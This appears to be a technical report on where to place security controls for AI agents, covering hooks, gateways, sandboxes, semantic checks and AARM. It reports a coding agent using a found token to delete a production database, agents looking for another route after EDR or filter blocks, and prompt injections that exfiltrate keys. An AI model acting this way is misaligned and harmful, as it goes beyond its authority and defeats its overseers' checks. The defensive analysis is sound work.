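Revocation is harder with several agents. Zhou and Zhang describe agents that keep working after the first agent has changed its plan, and queued messages that go out after someone has withdrawn approval. They also describe VERA, a system that can revoke one delegation without cutting off an agent that others still use. If two teams share a translation agent and one withdraws its permission, the agent keeps working for the other. A company without such a system can issue short-lived tokens and require a fresh check just before an agent sends a message or makes a payment.

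### Resources an agent acquires while working

Even a permitted action can give an agent new authority. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes an agent that may spend $20 on one cloud machine that can only read data. Its token permits the purchase, the payment is correct, and the provider delivers the machine. But the machine comes with an administrator credential, so the agent can now do far more than its token allows.

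The price of a service is a poor guide to its security risk. In one example, an agent uses four aliases to sign up for four free helper agents when the company meant to allow one. In another, an agent gets a refund for a purchase but keeps the credential that came with it. Revoking the agent's original token might leave that credential working.

Zhu and Wang propose quarantining each new resource. A separate program queries the provider to find out what the resource can actually do and compares the result with the limits of the task. If the resource is within those limits, the agent gets a reference that works only through this program and never receives the underlying credential.

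Zhu and Wang tested the rules on 60 prepared sequences of events. The rules accepted all 20 safe sequences and rejected all 40 unsafe ones. In a test with Docker containers, both safe cases ran and none of the 16 unsafe cases started an unauthorised container. They wrote the cases themselves. The design also assumes that every purchase and every new credential passes through the quarantine, but an agent with a browser and a company credit card could avoid it.

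Large cloud providers offer some protection against agents gaining extra access. AWS has one permission for starting a machine and another for attaching a particular role to it, and Google Cloud has a similar rule. A company can therefore let an agent start machines but attach only one limited role. It can also withhold permission to create accounts or API keys, which few agents need.

### Who is acting and whether the action is wanted

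Identity vendors such as Okta tend to present identity as the main place to control agents. They have a good case when an agent works only in business applications, because the company can set and withdraw the agent's rights even if a vendor runs it. The company's logs can also show both the agent and the person responsible.

The main objection is that a valid identity is a poor guide to what an agent will do with its rights. Otsuka and colleagues note that the same model can respond differently to the same input, so a credential can't guarantee its behaviour. Valenzuela's demonstration agent had the expected identity when it sent out the credentials it had found. The agent that deleted a developer's live files needed only ordinary access to a laptop's disk, which delegated tokens don't control.

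Much of the disagreement is about how precisely someone can describe a task in advance. PAUTH suggests that when a task determines the amount and recipient of a payment, a service can check whether the payment is wanted. The service can't do this for text that the agent has to compose. PAUTH treats such text as unpredictable and asks the user about any call that contains it. A coding agent would presumably trigger a question each time it submitted a patch to a repository that used PAUTH.

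Biometric Update reports that NIST's principles also combine delegation, minimal access, separate policies and fixed access decisions to stop a confused deputy, and that NIST considers guardrails alone insufficient. For the invoice agent, a company can put most of its effort into identity and payment rules, because nearly everything the agent does passes through the accounting and payment systems. For a coding agent on a laptop, the repository's rules protect production, but the company still needs a sandbox to protect local files and an egress proxy to stop data from leaving.

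## Controls inside the agent's software and checks on meaning

Sandboxes, proxies and delegated tokens limit an agent in ways that don't depend on the user's request. The harness has the whole session context, so checks there have the most information for judging whether an action fits the task, but the harness is also one of the easier places to tamper with.

*Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (Errico, 2026), a specification for systems that check agents' actions before they happen, describes a trade-off between how much context a check has and how hard it is to bypass. Errico rates the available context as full inside the agent's software, limited at a tool gateway and absent in the kernel. Resistance to bypass is rated medium inside the software, high at the gateway and very high in the kernel. These ratings are Errico's judgement, not measurements.

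### Hooks before each tool call

A company usually adds its own controls to the harness of a vendor's coding agent through hooks. Anthropic's *Hooks reference* gives the example of a rule against deleting whole folders. When Claude requests a shell command that would remove a build folder, Claude Code first runs the company's script and passes it the tool's name, the full command, the working folder and the location of the session transcript. The script finds the forbidden option and returns "deny" with a reason. Claude Code then cancels the call and gives the model the reason so it can try something else.

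A hook can also call a web service, a tool on an MCP server or another model. The hook's main input is the tool call. It can also read the session transcript, but Claude Code writes the transcript with a delay, so the latest messages may be missing. A hook can't track what a command does after it starts, which is why the tool-call filters in the ActPlane study missed most violations made through scripts.

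By default, if a hook script in Claude Code crashes, has the wrong path or exceeds its time limit (normally ten minutes), the tool call continues to the ordinary permission rules. Exit code 1, the usual sign of failure, doesn't block the call either, because only code 2 does. A company can now set script and web-service hooks to block the call when they fail. Errico's specification would require this, since it forbids any failure mode that skips the check.

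Hooks can fail without anyone noticing. In *Hooks not firing. Cannot have guardrails*, a thread on the Cursor code editor's forum, a user's hook blocked commands in manual tests but allowed them in real sessions. On Windows, Cursor added an invisible character before the data it sent to the hook. The script couldn't read the data, so its error handling allowed the commands by default.

A developer can delete a hook in a personal or project settings file, and so can an agent with permission to edit that file. A user raised this objection in *Company wide*, a thread Aidan_Do1 started on the same forum, and the reply was to distribute hooks through device management or team settings. In Claude Code, users can't switch off hooks that an administrator installs this way, and the administrator can block all others. GitHub's *hooks reference* describes similar policy files, which need elevated privileges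 to install, for its Copilot agent. A developer with administrator rights on the laptop could presumably still remove them.

### Blocking hooks in the main coding agents

By late 2026, at least six coding agents had hooks that let a company run its own check before a tool call and block the call. Arcjet's *AI Agent Security Architecture* lists Claude Code, GitHub Copilot, Cursor, OpenAI's Codex and Muse Code. Arcjet sells a policy service that works through these hooks, so it has a reason to favour them. Mistral's Vibe also has one, which runs before the user is asked to approve the call.

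Coverage varies widely between products. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Hooks* described the Codex feature as "a guardrail rather than a complete enforcement boundary", because Codex can often do the same work with another tool.

| Agent | What a hook can check | Gap | How a company enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Every tool call except the one that ends the conversation | Failed hooks let calls through by default | Managed settings |
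| Codex (May 2026) | Simple shell commands, file edits, MCP calls | Web searches and some shell commands | Managed requirements |
| Cursor | Shell commands, MCP calls, file reads, prompts | MCP hooks don't run in cloud agents | Team settings or device management |
| GitHub Copilot | Tool calls | Agent definitions hosted remotely or by the organisation don't run the hooks written into them | Protected policy files |

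A company that uses two of these products can't assume that a rule will work the same way in both. For instance, a hook that blocks certain web searches would work in Claude Code but not in the May version of Codex, which didn't run hooks for web searches.

### Checks built into the company's own agent

A company that writes its own agent can put a check around each tool function. In Arcjet's example of a refund, the check runs just before the program calls the payment service, and it has the customer's identity, the order, the amount and the earlier steps of the task. It can refuse the refund, ask for approval or reduce the amount. If the policy service is down, the program can carry on with read-only tools. A network proxy in the same position often produces only a failed connection, and the program may then retry a payment that has already gone through.

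These checks protect only the tools that developers wrap. A developer may forget the check when adding a tool, or a tool may call other code that bypasses it. Arcjet recommends one shared wrapper for all consequential operations, with tests to confirm that refused actions never run.

A stronger objection, from *Governed MCP* (Son, 2026), is that many safety libraries run in the same process as the agent, so a few lines of Python can defeat them. Without exploiting a bug in the library, the code can leave it out, replace its checking function with one that approves everything, or change the verdict from "refused" to "allowed" before the program reads it.

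The attack requires a way to run or change code in that process. An agent has one if it runs its own Python inside the application or edits the application's source files, but a model that can only choose from a fixed list of tools does not. A company can therefore make these libraries much safer by running everything the agent writes in a separate sandbox.

### Approval prompts

The person reading an approval prompt knows what the task was meant to achieve, so they may be the best judge of an action. But the prompt may show little more than a tool name or a long shell command. OpenAI recommends showing the proposed effect, the affected resource and the destination.

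Users can defeat approval prompts by approving everything. Claude Code also has a mode that skips the prompts, including those for changes to the project's settings folder, which can contain its hooks. Anthropic recommends this mode only inside isolated containers or virtual machines, and administrators can disable it.

An attacker can also target the approval prompt. Errico cites research in which attackers forged approval dialogs or made them show a different action from the one that would run. Someone who reads the dialog carefully may therefore still approve the wrong action.

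### Hooks for hosted agents

A company can't add code to an agent that runs on a vendor's servers unless the vendor provides a way to do so. Errico proposes that vendors send each planned action to a policy service the customer controls and wait for its answer before running the tool. The customer should be able to allow, refuse, change or postpone the action, and to have it refused automatically if the service doesn't answer in time.

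The context available for a check depends on what the vendor sends. The tool name, its arguments and the user's identity are enough to enforce a ban on certain tools, but not to judge whether the action fits the conversation. The vendor also runs the hook and could switch it off or forget to connect a new tool to it, and the customer might have no way to tell.

Some coding agents already run hooks on the vendor's servers. Claude Code's cloud sessions support the same hook events as local sessions, but they don't read the settings file on the developer's laptop, so personal hooks defined there don't run. Cursor's cloud agents run hooks from the repository and from the company's team settings. Cursor has not enabled MCP hooks for these agents because they can start in a read-only environment where hooks don't load.

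If a vendor offers no hook, Errico suggests putting the check in the tools and programming interfaces that the company runs itself. The check then covers only those.

### Two permitted actions that make a leak

Errico describes an agent that is allowed to query the customer database and email business partners. It runs a query that returns every customer record, then emails the results to an analyst at a partner firm. The rules allow each step, so a check that handles each call separately approves both, even though together they send personal data outside the company.

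The email alone may look normal. The recipient is an approved partner, and the agent may have summarised or reworded the records, so a search for account numbers could find nothing. The same email would be fine if the agent had read only a public price list. To tell the two cases apart, the check needs the session context, which here includes the agent's earlier reading of customer data.

A system can record that fact when the query runs. Errico's specification requires it to classify the data an agent reads, using labels on the source or patterns in the text, and to keep the result for the rest of the session. When the email call arrives, the check uses this record.

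A fixed rule could then refuse all outside email after the agent has read customer data, much as Muruaga's gateway refuses listed combinations. That rule would also stop the agent from replying to a customer whose order it had looked up, or from sending the records to the partner under a contract, as the user had asked. Someone could write exceptions, but only for tasks they think of in advance. For other tasks, the check has to compare the action with what the user asked for.

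A session can go wrong in this way without an attacker. In another of Errico's examples, a user asks for help preparing for a client meeting. The agent reads the client's account and emails, notices a mention of a competitor's prices, searches for more on the competitor and ends up in confidential strategy documents. Each step follows plausibly from the last. Errico suggests measuring how far each action's meaning is from the original request, and pausing when the distance passes a threshold. The specification doesn't test this, and a useful agent may also have to go far beyond the user's wording. For example, a request to "fix the login bug" could lead to a database setting.

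An agent could also save the records to a file and email the file a day later, in a new session whose context may not include the query. The check would then need labels that stay with the file, which ActPlane can provide on a single machine.

### Where a semantic check can run

A semantic check can run as a hook in the harness. Anthropic lets a company send a tool call to a Claude model with a written question and block the call if the model rejects it. An experimental version starts a second agent that can read files before it answers. OpenAI calls reviewers of this kind guardian agents.

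At a gateway, a check on meaning receives the tool calls and their results, but it receives the user's request only if the harness passes it on. An ordinary kernel gives such a check the least information, because system calls don't include the meaning of an action. Son avoids this by building an operating system, Anima OS, in which agents request tools directly from the kernel, so the kernel receives the MCP call with its name and arguments still readable.

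### The Governed MCP experiment

Agents on Anima OS run as WebAssembly, a portable program format, inside a sandbox. Every tool call from that sandbox passes through six layers in the kernel:

1. a check that the call has the right format
2. a list of tools that agents of each trust level may use
3. a limit on the number of calls
4. a text filter for known attack phrases
5. a semantic check
6. twelve fixed policy rules, such as a ban on commands that touch the system's password file

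For the semantic check, the kernel asks a small language model whether the tool call is dangerous. Son compares the scores the model gives to the two possible answers, such as "Safe" and "Dangerous", which is faster than having it write an answer word by word. The kernel blocks the call if the model's confidence in "Dangerous" is above 90%. Between 70% and 90%, it lets the call through and logs a warning. If the model isn't running, the kernel refuses every call.

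Son wrote 101 test calls and labelled 37 as dangerous and 64 as harmless. The full system caught 30 of the dangerous calls and wrongly blocked nine harmless ones. Its precision, the share of blocked calls that really were dangerous, was 30 out of 39, or 0.769. Its recall, the share of dangerous calls that it blocked, was 30 out of 37, or 0.811. F1 combines the two in one number between 0 and 1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

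This gives an F1 score of 0.789. F1 is high only when precision and recall are both high. It does not count harmless calls that the system correctly allows, so a system that refused all 101 calls would still score 0.536.

Son then removed layers and repeated the test. The number of false alarms in the last three rows follows from the scores.

| Version | Dangerous calls blocked, of 37 | Harmless calls blocked, of 64 | F1 |
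|---|---|---|---|
| All six layers | 30 | 9 | 0.789 |
| Without the text filter | 31 | 9 | 0.805 |
| Without the semantic check | 10 | 9 | 0.357 |
| Without either | 9 | 9 | 0.327 |

In this test, the semantic check raised the number of blocked attacks from 10 to 30 of the 37 dangerous calls. It didn't increase the number of false alarms.

The test is weaker evidence about fixed rules in general, because Son also wrote the rules that did so badly. Some of the dangerous calls tried to send data out or reach internal addresses, and a strict egress list might have stopped those without a model. The experiment also compares layers rather than locations, so it gives no reason to think the same check would perform worse in a gateway or a harness. The case for putting the check in the kernel depends on how hard the kernel is to bypass, and Son reports that six kinds of system call on Anima OS, including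 one for fetching data, don't yet go through the gateway.

#### Errors and delay

One of the calls that got through was a short loop that added a dot to the start of every filename in a web server's folder. Renaming files is usually harmless, but here it would have hidden the whole website. The model had the command but no information about what the folder was for.

Results also vary with the test. On 260 other operating-system actions, the full system blocked 169 of 176 dangerous ones and no harmless ones. This test favours the system, because Son had added calibration, a better prompt and extra rules that raised accuracy on the same set from 64.8% to 97.3%. On XSTest, a public set that includes harmless questions with alarming wording, the semantic check alone flagged between 52% and 86% of the harmless questions, depending on the model. XSTest uses chat questions rather than tool calls,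 but the results suggest that a change of subject could cause many more false alarms.

When Son ran the models in ordinary software on a desktop computer, one check took 332 to 556 milliseconds, depending on the model. The other five layers and the log together took about 11 microseconds. On Anima OS itself, a check on the longer 260-action set took about 2.6 seconds, because the system processes the prompt one token at a time. A task with 100 tool calls would wait about 36 seconds at 358 milliseconds per check, and more than four minutes at 2.6 seconds. Son's kernel also runs one check at a time, so checks from several busy agents would queue. A company could reduce the delay by sending only consequential actions to the model.

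### When the checking model is misled

Arcjet warns that a supervising model can receive the same poisoned documents as the agent and be manipulated by the same instructions. Limiting what the supervising model reads reduces this risk. Son's check gets only the tool call, so a malicious web page can influence it only through the arguments the agent writes. But the check also has no record that the agent read the customer database, so it would probably approve the email to the partner. A check that reads the whole session could catch that leak, but it would also read whatever the attacker planted there.

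The usual reply is to limit what the model's verdict can do. If fixed rules run first and the model can only refuse an action or send it to a person for review, an attacker who fools the model still can't get past the fixed rules. Arcjet adds that software should treat an unreadable answer from the model as a refusal when the action is a payment, a deletion or an external message.

This fits OpenAI's advice not to rely on a model's review alone where an effect must never happen automatically. The model can still point out ambiguity and recommend that someone else decide. For the customer database, a fixed limit of 20 records per session would cap the loss even if the model approved a bad email.

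This advice is hardest to follow when no fixed rule can separate good from bad, as with the wording of a message to an approved partner. The company then has to decide whether it could accept a wrong verdict. If not, it should keep the sensitive data away from that agent or have a person approve each message.

### Context from a compromised agent

Session context is useful only if it is true, a limit Tran and colleagues accept in their own network design. A compromised agent could, for example, describe a theft as a backup the user requested.

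A company can reduce the problem by taking the context from records the agent can't write to. The harness can store the user's request when it arrives, before the model has read anything else, and a gateway can log tool calls and results as they pass. The company can then compare the agent's explanation of its actions with these records. The transcript that Claude Code gives to hooks is weaker evidence if the agent's commands can edit the transcript file.

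Errico goes further and treats the model, the harness and the agent's memory as untrusted. This is hard to reconcile with putting the check inside the harness, which has the most context. Errico therefore adds kernel rules as a backstop. These can still block a forbidden file or address after an attacker has taken over the harness, but they lack the harness's context, so they wouldn't recognise the customer email as a leak.

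### Fewer and clearer approvals

People tire of approval requests, as Claude Code's users did, and Errico notes that agents can make hundreds of calls a minute, far more than anyone can review. Asking for approval more often therefore adds little protection. A sandbox can remove many of the prompts, because the agent doesn't have to ask about actions that the sandbox makes safe.

The remaining prompts should cover actions that are harmful or hard to undo, and should include enough detail for the person to decide. "Allow the agent to send an email?" gives the reviewer almost no information. A tired reviewer has a reason to stop if the prompt names the partner firm, includes the message and shows that the agent has read 40,000 customer records in this session.

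## Assigning each rule to a layer: a worked example

No single layer suits every rule. A repository is the best place to stop an agent from merging its own code, but it has no record that the agent read a private file an hour earlier. The AARM specification (Errico, February 2026) helps match rules to layers. It sorts actions by how much context a decision needs and compares four places to make that decision.

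Errico has a stake in AARM's success and now co-chairs the working group that is still developing it. AARM grew out of product research at Vanta, which sells compliance software, and Vanta gave it to the Cloud Security Alliance in April 2026. At that point its registry listed 42 companies, and three had passed a conformance review (Errico, 2026, *Vanta donates AARM to the Cloud Security Alliance*).

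### Four classes of action

Some actions are always forbidden, such as deleting the production database. The system refuses them regardless of context, so an attacker gains nothing by planting a fake urgent request from the chief executive.

Other actions are allowed unless the context rules them out. For example, the agent may email a partner firm until it has read customer records.

In a third class, the system blocks the action unless context supports it. For example, it should normally stop an agent from deleting database records. But if the user asked the agent to "clean up my test data from yesterday" and the records belong to that user, the system can allow the deletion or ask a person to confirm it.

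The last class covers actions that the system can't yet judge, such as changing credentials outside the usual maintenance window after a vague request. The system defers the action and any later step that depends on its result, and lets unrelated work continue. If nobody resolves the deferral within a time limit, the system refuses the action. Errico also wants a cap on the number of deferred actions.

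If context can turn a refusal into permission, an attacker might plant the sentence "the user has approved this deletion" in a file. Only records that the agent can't write to should count as support for granting permission.

### The ratings and a measurement of coverage

AARM's four architectures are a tool gateway, a check inside the agent's software, a kernel monitor, and a hook that a vendor provides in its own service. The ratings in the table below are the analysis of one author, Errico, who leaves speed measurements to later work.

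Toyoda, Leung and U (2026), in *guardscope*, examined how many of an agent's actions each position can check at all. They listed 15 routes by which an agent's decision can take effect, including calls to remote tool servers, shell commands, direct network connections and jobs handed to the system's scheduler, and worked out which routes pass through each position. The last column gives their counts, leaving out routes where that depends on the set-up.

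| Position of the check | Bypass resistance | Understanding of the action | Context | Routes checked, of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool gateway | High | High | Limited | 1, or 3 if local tool servers also go through it |
| Agent's software | Medium | Very high | Full | 5 |
| Kernel | Very high | Low | None | 13 |
| Vendor's hook | Depends on the vendor | Depends on the vendor | Depends on the vendor | Not assessed |

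The gateway can have a high rating and a low count because most of a coding agent's actions never reach it. The web version of the AARM specification, Errico's *Autonomous Action Runtime Management* (2026), requires that no action bypass the control, yet Errico's comparison lists a gateway as sufficient on its own. A gateway can be enough for an agent that acts only through the gateway's tools, but not for one with a shell.

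Toyoda and colleagues also tested real products by replaying 15 fixed actions without a model while a separate sensor in the kernel recorded what happened. A harness check combined with a gateway covered all seven tool calls but none of the other eight actions, which were file writes, program launches, direct connections and credential reads. ActPlane, the kernel system, covered seven of those eight but none of the tool calls, because it had no hooks for them. A harness check and ActPlane together would have covered 14 of the 15 actions.

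The test covered only four of the 15 routes, so most of the counts in the table rest on reasoning. "Checked" means that the control had a chance to decide, even if it decided wrongly. The count for harness checks may be too low for some products. Toyoda and colleagues use Claude Code's file edits as an example of a route that such checks miss, but a Claude Code hook can check an edit before it happens.

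When an action passes through two positions, the choice between them may matter less than the rule. *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (2026) enforced the same eight rules at a gateway and in a managed runtime, a system that runs the agent's workflow and keeps its state. The rules covered cases such as replayed approvals and unauthorized writes. Both versions reached the same decisions in every scripted test, and neither made a wrong decision in 1,012 calls by live models. The runtime used more memory but kept a fuller record of each task. For fixed rules like these, a company can choose the position that covers the largest share of relevant actions and is hardest to bypass.

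### Eight rules for the parser bug

Suppose the developer in OpenAI's parser example runs the coding agent on a company laptop, and the planted text in the repository contains instructions for the agent to install an unapproved package and switch off a security test.

OpenAI recommends package and repository rules against the unsafe change, authority to propose a fix but not to merge it, and egress controls. The table below illustrates this advice with specific rules and adds some that protect the laptop. For each rule, the architect has to find where the harm would occur, then check whether a control there has enough information to allow or block the action.

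| Rule | AARM class | Layer closest to the effect | Backstop |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent never merges a change | Always forbidden | Repository: protected main branch | A token without the right to merge |
| Nobody weakens a security test without its owner's approval | Denied unless context supports it | Repository: required review by the owner | Build server runs its own copy of the test |
| A new package waits for review before it enters the product | Deferred | Repository: package check on each pull request | Build server downloads only from the company's package registry |
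| The laptop downloads only approved packages | Always forbidden to do otherwise | Egress proxy, with the company's package registry as the only source | Sandbox limits what an installed package can do |
| The agent writes only in the project folder | Always forbidden to do otherwise | Sandbox | A separate user account with no access to other files |
| The agent reads no stored credentials | Always forbidden | Sandbox | EDR rules against credential theft |
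| Private code goes only to approved destinations | Always forbidden to do otherwise | Egress proxy that decrypts traffic | Proxy logs, which help only after a leak |
| Edits stay within the parser bug | Allowed unless context speaks against it | Semantic check in the harness | The person who reviews the pull request |

The merge ban belongs in the repository because every route to a merge ends there. None of AARM's four architectures places controls in the repository itself. Errico suggests checks at the company's own tools mainly as a fallback for agents that run on a vendor's servers. OpenAI's advice to place controls close to the effect works better for this rule, and following it requires only a repository setting.

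The repository can hold changes to the security test until the test's owner approves them. A sandbox can't protect it, because the test is in the project folder, where the agent has to write. Banning all changes would also be wrong, since a real parser fix can change what the test should expect.

Packages need two rules because they can do harm at two points. An install script runs on the laptop within seconds, long before a pull request exists, so a repository rule comes too late to stop it. A package that does no harm on the laptop could still introduce a flaw into the product, where the proxy can no longer block it.

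Five of the eight rules are bans that need no context. The company can enforce all five with settings and ordinary tools, and reserve the semantic check for the one rule that depends on the meaning of an edit.

#### What happens when the agent obeys the file

The agent runs the install command. The proxy blocks the public package site, and the company's registry doesn't carry the package. The agent may then look for another source, as Codex did when EDR software blocked its download. If the proxy allows all of github.com, the agent can fetch the package's source code from there.

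The install script now runs inside the sandbox, where it can change anything in the project folder but can't write outside it or read stored credentials. The agent might also copy the package's code into the project. A check that reads only the list of declared packages would miss that, but the reviewer would find a large amount of unexplained code in a small parser fix.

Next, the agent changes a settings file so that the security test no longer runs. Nothing on the laptop stops this. When the agent opens its pull request, the repository requests approval from the test's owner, and the build server still runs its own copy of the test. The company has lost some time. The remaining danger is that the owner and the reviewer both approve the change without reading it.

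The semantic check in the harness might have stopped the agent earlier, but it might also have read the same file and accepted the instruction, so none of the other seven rules depends on it.

### Illustrative calculation 1: two layers together

Suppose a hook misses 25% of bad actions and a sandbox misses 20%. The share that gets past both is:

missed by both = share the sandbox misses × share of those that the hook also misses

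If the sandbox and the hook fail independently, the hook misses 25% of the bad actions that get past the sandbox, so 20% × 25% = 5% of all bad actions get past both. If the hook misses everything the sandbox misses, 20% × 100% = 20% get through, and the hook adds no protection. If it misses 60% of what the sandbox misses, 12% get through. These figures are invented, but the same calculation works for any two layers. A security team can estimate the overlap by collecting bad actions that one layer missed and testing the other layer on them.

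Layers tend to fail together when they lack the same information. In the tests by Toyoda and colleagues, the eight actions that escaped the harness check also escaped the gateway, because they passed through neither. Adding a gateway behind a harness check can lead to better-informed decisions about tool calls, but it doesn't stop a script that opens its own connection. Either one is better combined with a sandbox or kernel check.

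Combining layers can also reopen a route that one of them had closed. Singh and Srinivasa (2026), in *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, gave a coding agent tasks that sometimes required an upload to an approved service. A sandbox without network access prevented every harmful effect they looked for, but it also made the tasks that needed the network fail. They then added a program outside the sandbox that sent any request a guard had approved. The uploads worked again, but so did some of the attacks, because the guard approved requests by destination and a planted instruction had led the agent to put a secret into a request to the approved service.

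Their next version searched each request for complete lines from the file of secrets. An agent got past it by sending the secret value without the label in front of it. Singh and Srinivasa used one model and wrote the tasks themselves, so the study is better evidence of how such a combination fails than of how often. The study is directly relevant to the rule about private code, for which the proxy also has to limit which account and project at an approved destination can receive data.

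The two protections for the security test are less likely to fail together because the owner's review fails if a person is careless, while the build server's copy fails if someone configured the server badly. A planted instruction might mislead the owner, but it can't change a server the agent can't access.

### Illustrative calculation 2: false alarms

Bad actions are rare, so even a modest error rate can produce more wrong blocks than correct ones. If 100 of 100,000 actions are bad, a check that stops 75% of the bad ones and wrongly blocks about 24% of the good ones (18 in every 76) makes 75 correct blocks and about 24,000 wrong ones.

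| Rate of wrong blocks | Bad actions stopped | Good actions blocked | Share of blocks that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 24% | 75 | About 23,700 | 0.3% |
| 0.1% | 75 | About 100 | 43% |

The rates in the first row come from ActPlane's compliance test. Zheng and colleagues designed the test's permitted runs to come close to breaking a rule, and some looked like violations but weren't. The rates are also for whole recorded runs, while the calculation treats each run as a single action. Most everyday actions don't come close to breaking a rule, so the real rate of wrong blocks should be much lower, but we can't tell from this test how much lower.

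The rate of wrong blocks therefore deserves at least as much attention as the detection rate. Raising detection from 75% to 95% would stop 20 more bad actions, while cutting wrong blocks from 24% to 0.1% would spare the developers more than 23,000 interruptions. People interrupted that often will look for a way to switch off the check.

Checking fewer actions also helps. Suppose a fixed rule sends only 2,000 of the 100,000 actions to the check, including all 100 bad ones. Even at the high rate, the check would then wrongly block about 450 good actions. This depends on the fixed rule selecting the bad actions, because the check never examines the rest.

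The merge ban avoids this problem because the agent never has a good reason to merge. Every block is therefore correct, no matter how many ordinary actions the agent also takes.

### Illustrative calculation 3: delay

A semantic check that takes 0.45 seconds, near the middle of the range Son measured, adds 18 seconds to a task with 40 tool calls. If only a tenth of the calls need the check, it adds 1.8 seconds. The fixed layers in Son's system would add less than half a millisecond in total across all 40 calls, so they can run on every call.

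In the parser task, the four calls worth a semantic check might be installing the package, editing the test settings, uploading the finished code and opening the pull request. The agent would read source files and run approved tests without one.

If 20 agents share a checking model that handles one request at a time, and they all send a call at once, the last call waits nine seconds. A company with many agents may therefore need several copies of the model.

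### Choosing the first layer

Errico advises companies to combine layers. For agents that a company runs itself, Errico suggests a check inside the software first, then a gateway for tool calls, then a kernel monitor as a backstop. For agents that a vendor runs, Errico suggests the vendor's hooks first, then checks on the company's own tools, along with contract terms that require the vendor to provide hooks.

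This order favours context, which suits an agent that can use only a fixed set of tools and whose main risk is a badly judged email. It suits a coding agent less well, because most of the rules in the parser example needed no context and a script could have bypassed a check inside the software. The procedure below therefore starts with the limits that are hardest to bypass and checks early whether the agent can run its own commands.

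1. In every deployment, turn on the limits that the important resources already offer, such as protected branches, payment thresholds and caps on the number of records.
2. If the company runs the machine and the agent can run commands or write scripts, start with a sandbox whose only way out is an egress proxy. This covers coding agents on laptops and on the company's servers. Add hooks or a tool gateway afterwards.
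3. If the company runs the machine and the agent can only choose from a fixed list of tools, start with a tool gateway. If the company wrote the agent, one shared wrapper around all the tools can do the same job. The agent has no shell with which to avoid either of them.
4. If the vendor runs the agent loop and the company runs the sandbox, start with the sandbox's network rules and the company's own gateway. Keep data out of the sandbox if the vendor must not see it.
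5. If the vendor runs everything, start with the agent's token and cut it down to the data and actions the task needs. Then put a gateway in front of any tools the company hosts, and use the vendor's hooks if they run before each action and can refuse it when the company's policy service doesn't answer.
6. Add semantic checks last, and only for the rules that nobody can write as a fixed limit. Give each one a backstop that doesn't read the same text.

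## Extending existing tools or buying an agent-specific product

Only one of the eight rules in the parser example needed a check on meaning, and ordinary tools could enforce the other seven. Companies that sell agent-specific products think such checks matter much more than this example suggests, and they doubt that endpoint, network and identity vendors will offer good ones soon.

The debate mixes three questions: whether agents require a new security function, whether a company needs a separate product for it, and whether such products will last as a category. The answers can differ. A company might need the function but get it from a vendor it already pays, or it might buy a specialist's product for a year or two, knowing that a larger vendor will probably absorb it.

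### Who is selling what

Zenity, which makes the most detailed case for a separate product, sells a platform for controlling agents. It raised $125 million in August 2026, and in December F5, which sells equipment and software that sits in front of companies' applications, agreed to buy it. RTTNews' *F5 To Acquire Zenity For Around $700 Mln; Raises FY27 Revenue Outlook* (2026) puts the price at about $700 million plus shares to retain staff, while Globes' *F5 to acquire Israeli cybersecurity co Zenity for $900m* puts the total at $900 million.

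Evoke Security (2026), a much smaller startup, announced $4 million of early funding in February. Its chief executive, Jason Rebholz, argues that established vendors are too slow. Palo Alto Networks sells both EDR and a newer product for agents on endpoints.

### Permission and purpose

Zenity argues that older security tools can all approve an action that has nothing to do with the agent's task. A network security service checks where traffic goes, EDR checks whether a program behaves like malware, and a credential manager checks whether a key is valid and properly scoped.

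Its main example is PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. On 25 April 2026, a Cursor coding agent was fixing a credential problem in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. When it got stuck, it found an access token for Railway, the hosting provider, in an unrelated file. Someone had created the token to manage web domains, but it could also delete storage. The agent used it to delete the volume that held the production database. Railway's backups were in the same volume, so this deleted them too. The deletion took nine seconds, and the newest backup PocketOS could recover was three months old.

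Railway accepted the deletion request because the token was genuine, and no attacker was involved. Written instructions had forbidden this kind of action, but nothing enforced them. Zenity concludes that only a check on the agent's purpose would have caught the deletion.

Ordinary limits could also have caught it without working out what the agent was trying to do. The deletion would have failed with a token that worked only for domains, although Zenity's account suggests that Railway may not have offered narrower tokens. A sandbox could have hidden the file containing the token from the agent. A backup with a different provider wouldn't have prevented the deletion but would have made recovery much easier.

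Zenity still has a point, because someone at PocketOS would have had to notice the danger beforehand, whereas a check on the agent's purpose can catch a permissions mistake that nobody knew about. Such a check can also miss the mistake, and Zenity doesn't report testing its own product on the same sequence of actions.

Existing tools would have a harder time stopping an attack that Zenity demonstrated in 2025. Zenity hid instructions in a document that a user gave to ChatGPT. ChatGPT then searched the user's connected Google Drive for API keys and put them in the web address of an image stored on Microsoft's cloud. The address passed ChatGPT's own safety filter, and to a network tool, the request for that image would have looked like an ordinary visit to a trusted Microsoft service. A company could have reduced the damage by limiting what ChatGPT could read in Google Drive, but it could not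 realistically have blocked all of Microsoft's cloud.

The same research raises doubts about security checks that judge what text means. In one variant, the hidden instructions got past the model's safeguards by avoiding terms such as "API keys". A security product that uses a model to judge the agent's session will read some of the same disguised text. According to Wallsten and Lam, two organisations that answered NIST's request cited adaptive attacks that beat defences against injection and jailbreaks more than 90% of the time. Zenity says it evaluates the agent's behaviour rather than its prompts. Behaviour should be harder to disguise, and a buyer can test whether it is.

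### Who has the whole session

Help Net Security's *Zenity advances AI governance with Runtime Boundaries* (2026) describes a Zenity product designed to decide whether to allow an agent's requested action, block it or end the run. The decision depends on the action itself, the agent's identity, the data and tools it has already used, its earlier steps and the company's policy. The product targets agents that work for hours or days, where a series of harmless-looking steps can add up to a leak.

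Zenity is largely right that older tools lack this full record. But the harness has nearly all of it, and a company can often add its own checks there.

Evoke collects data through a sensor on the endpoint for local agents, a browser extension for online services, and a code library and proxy for agents that a company runs in production. Older tools operate in the same places and have the same gaps. For example, a browser extension can record what an employee types into a hosted assistant, but it probably can't inspect what the assistant then does on the vendor's servers. A product purpose-built to interpret agent data may still be unable to get that data or stop an agent's action.

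F5 gives a similar reason for buying Zenity. It argues that context alone can only raise an alert, and that control without context can block legitimate work. F5 wants to combine Zenity's knowledge of each agent with its own products, which sit in front of applications and models. This reasoning supports the need for a new function, but also suggests that the function works best in a product that already controls the traffic.

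### How fast the established vendors are moving

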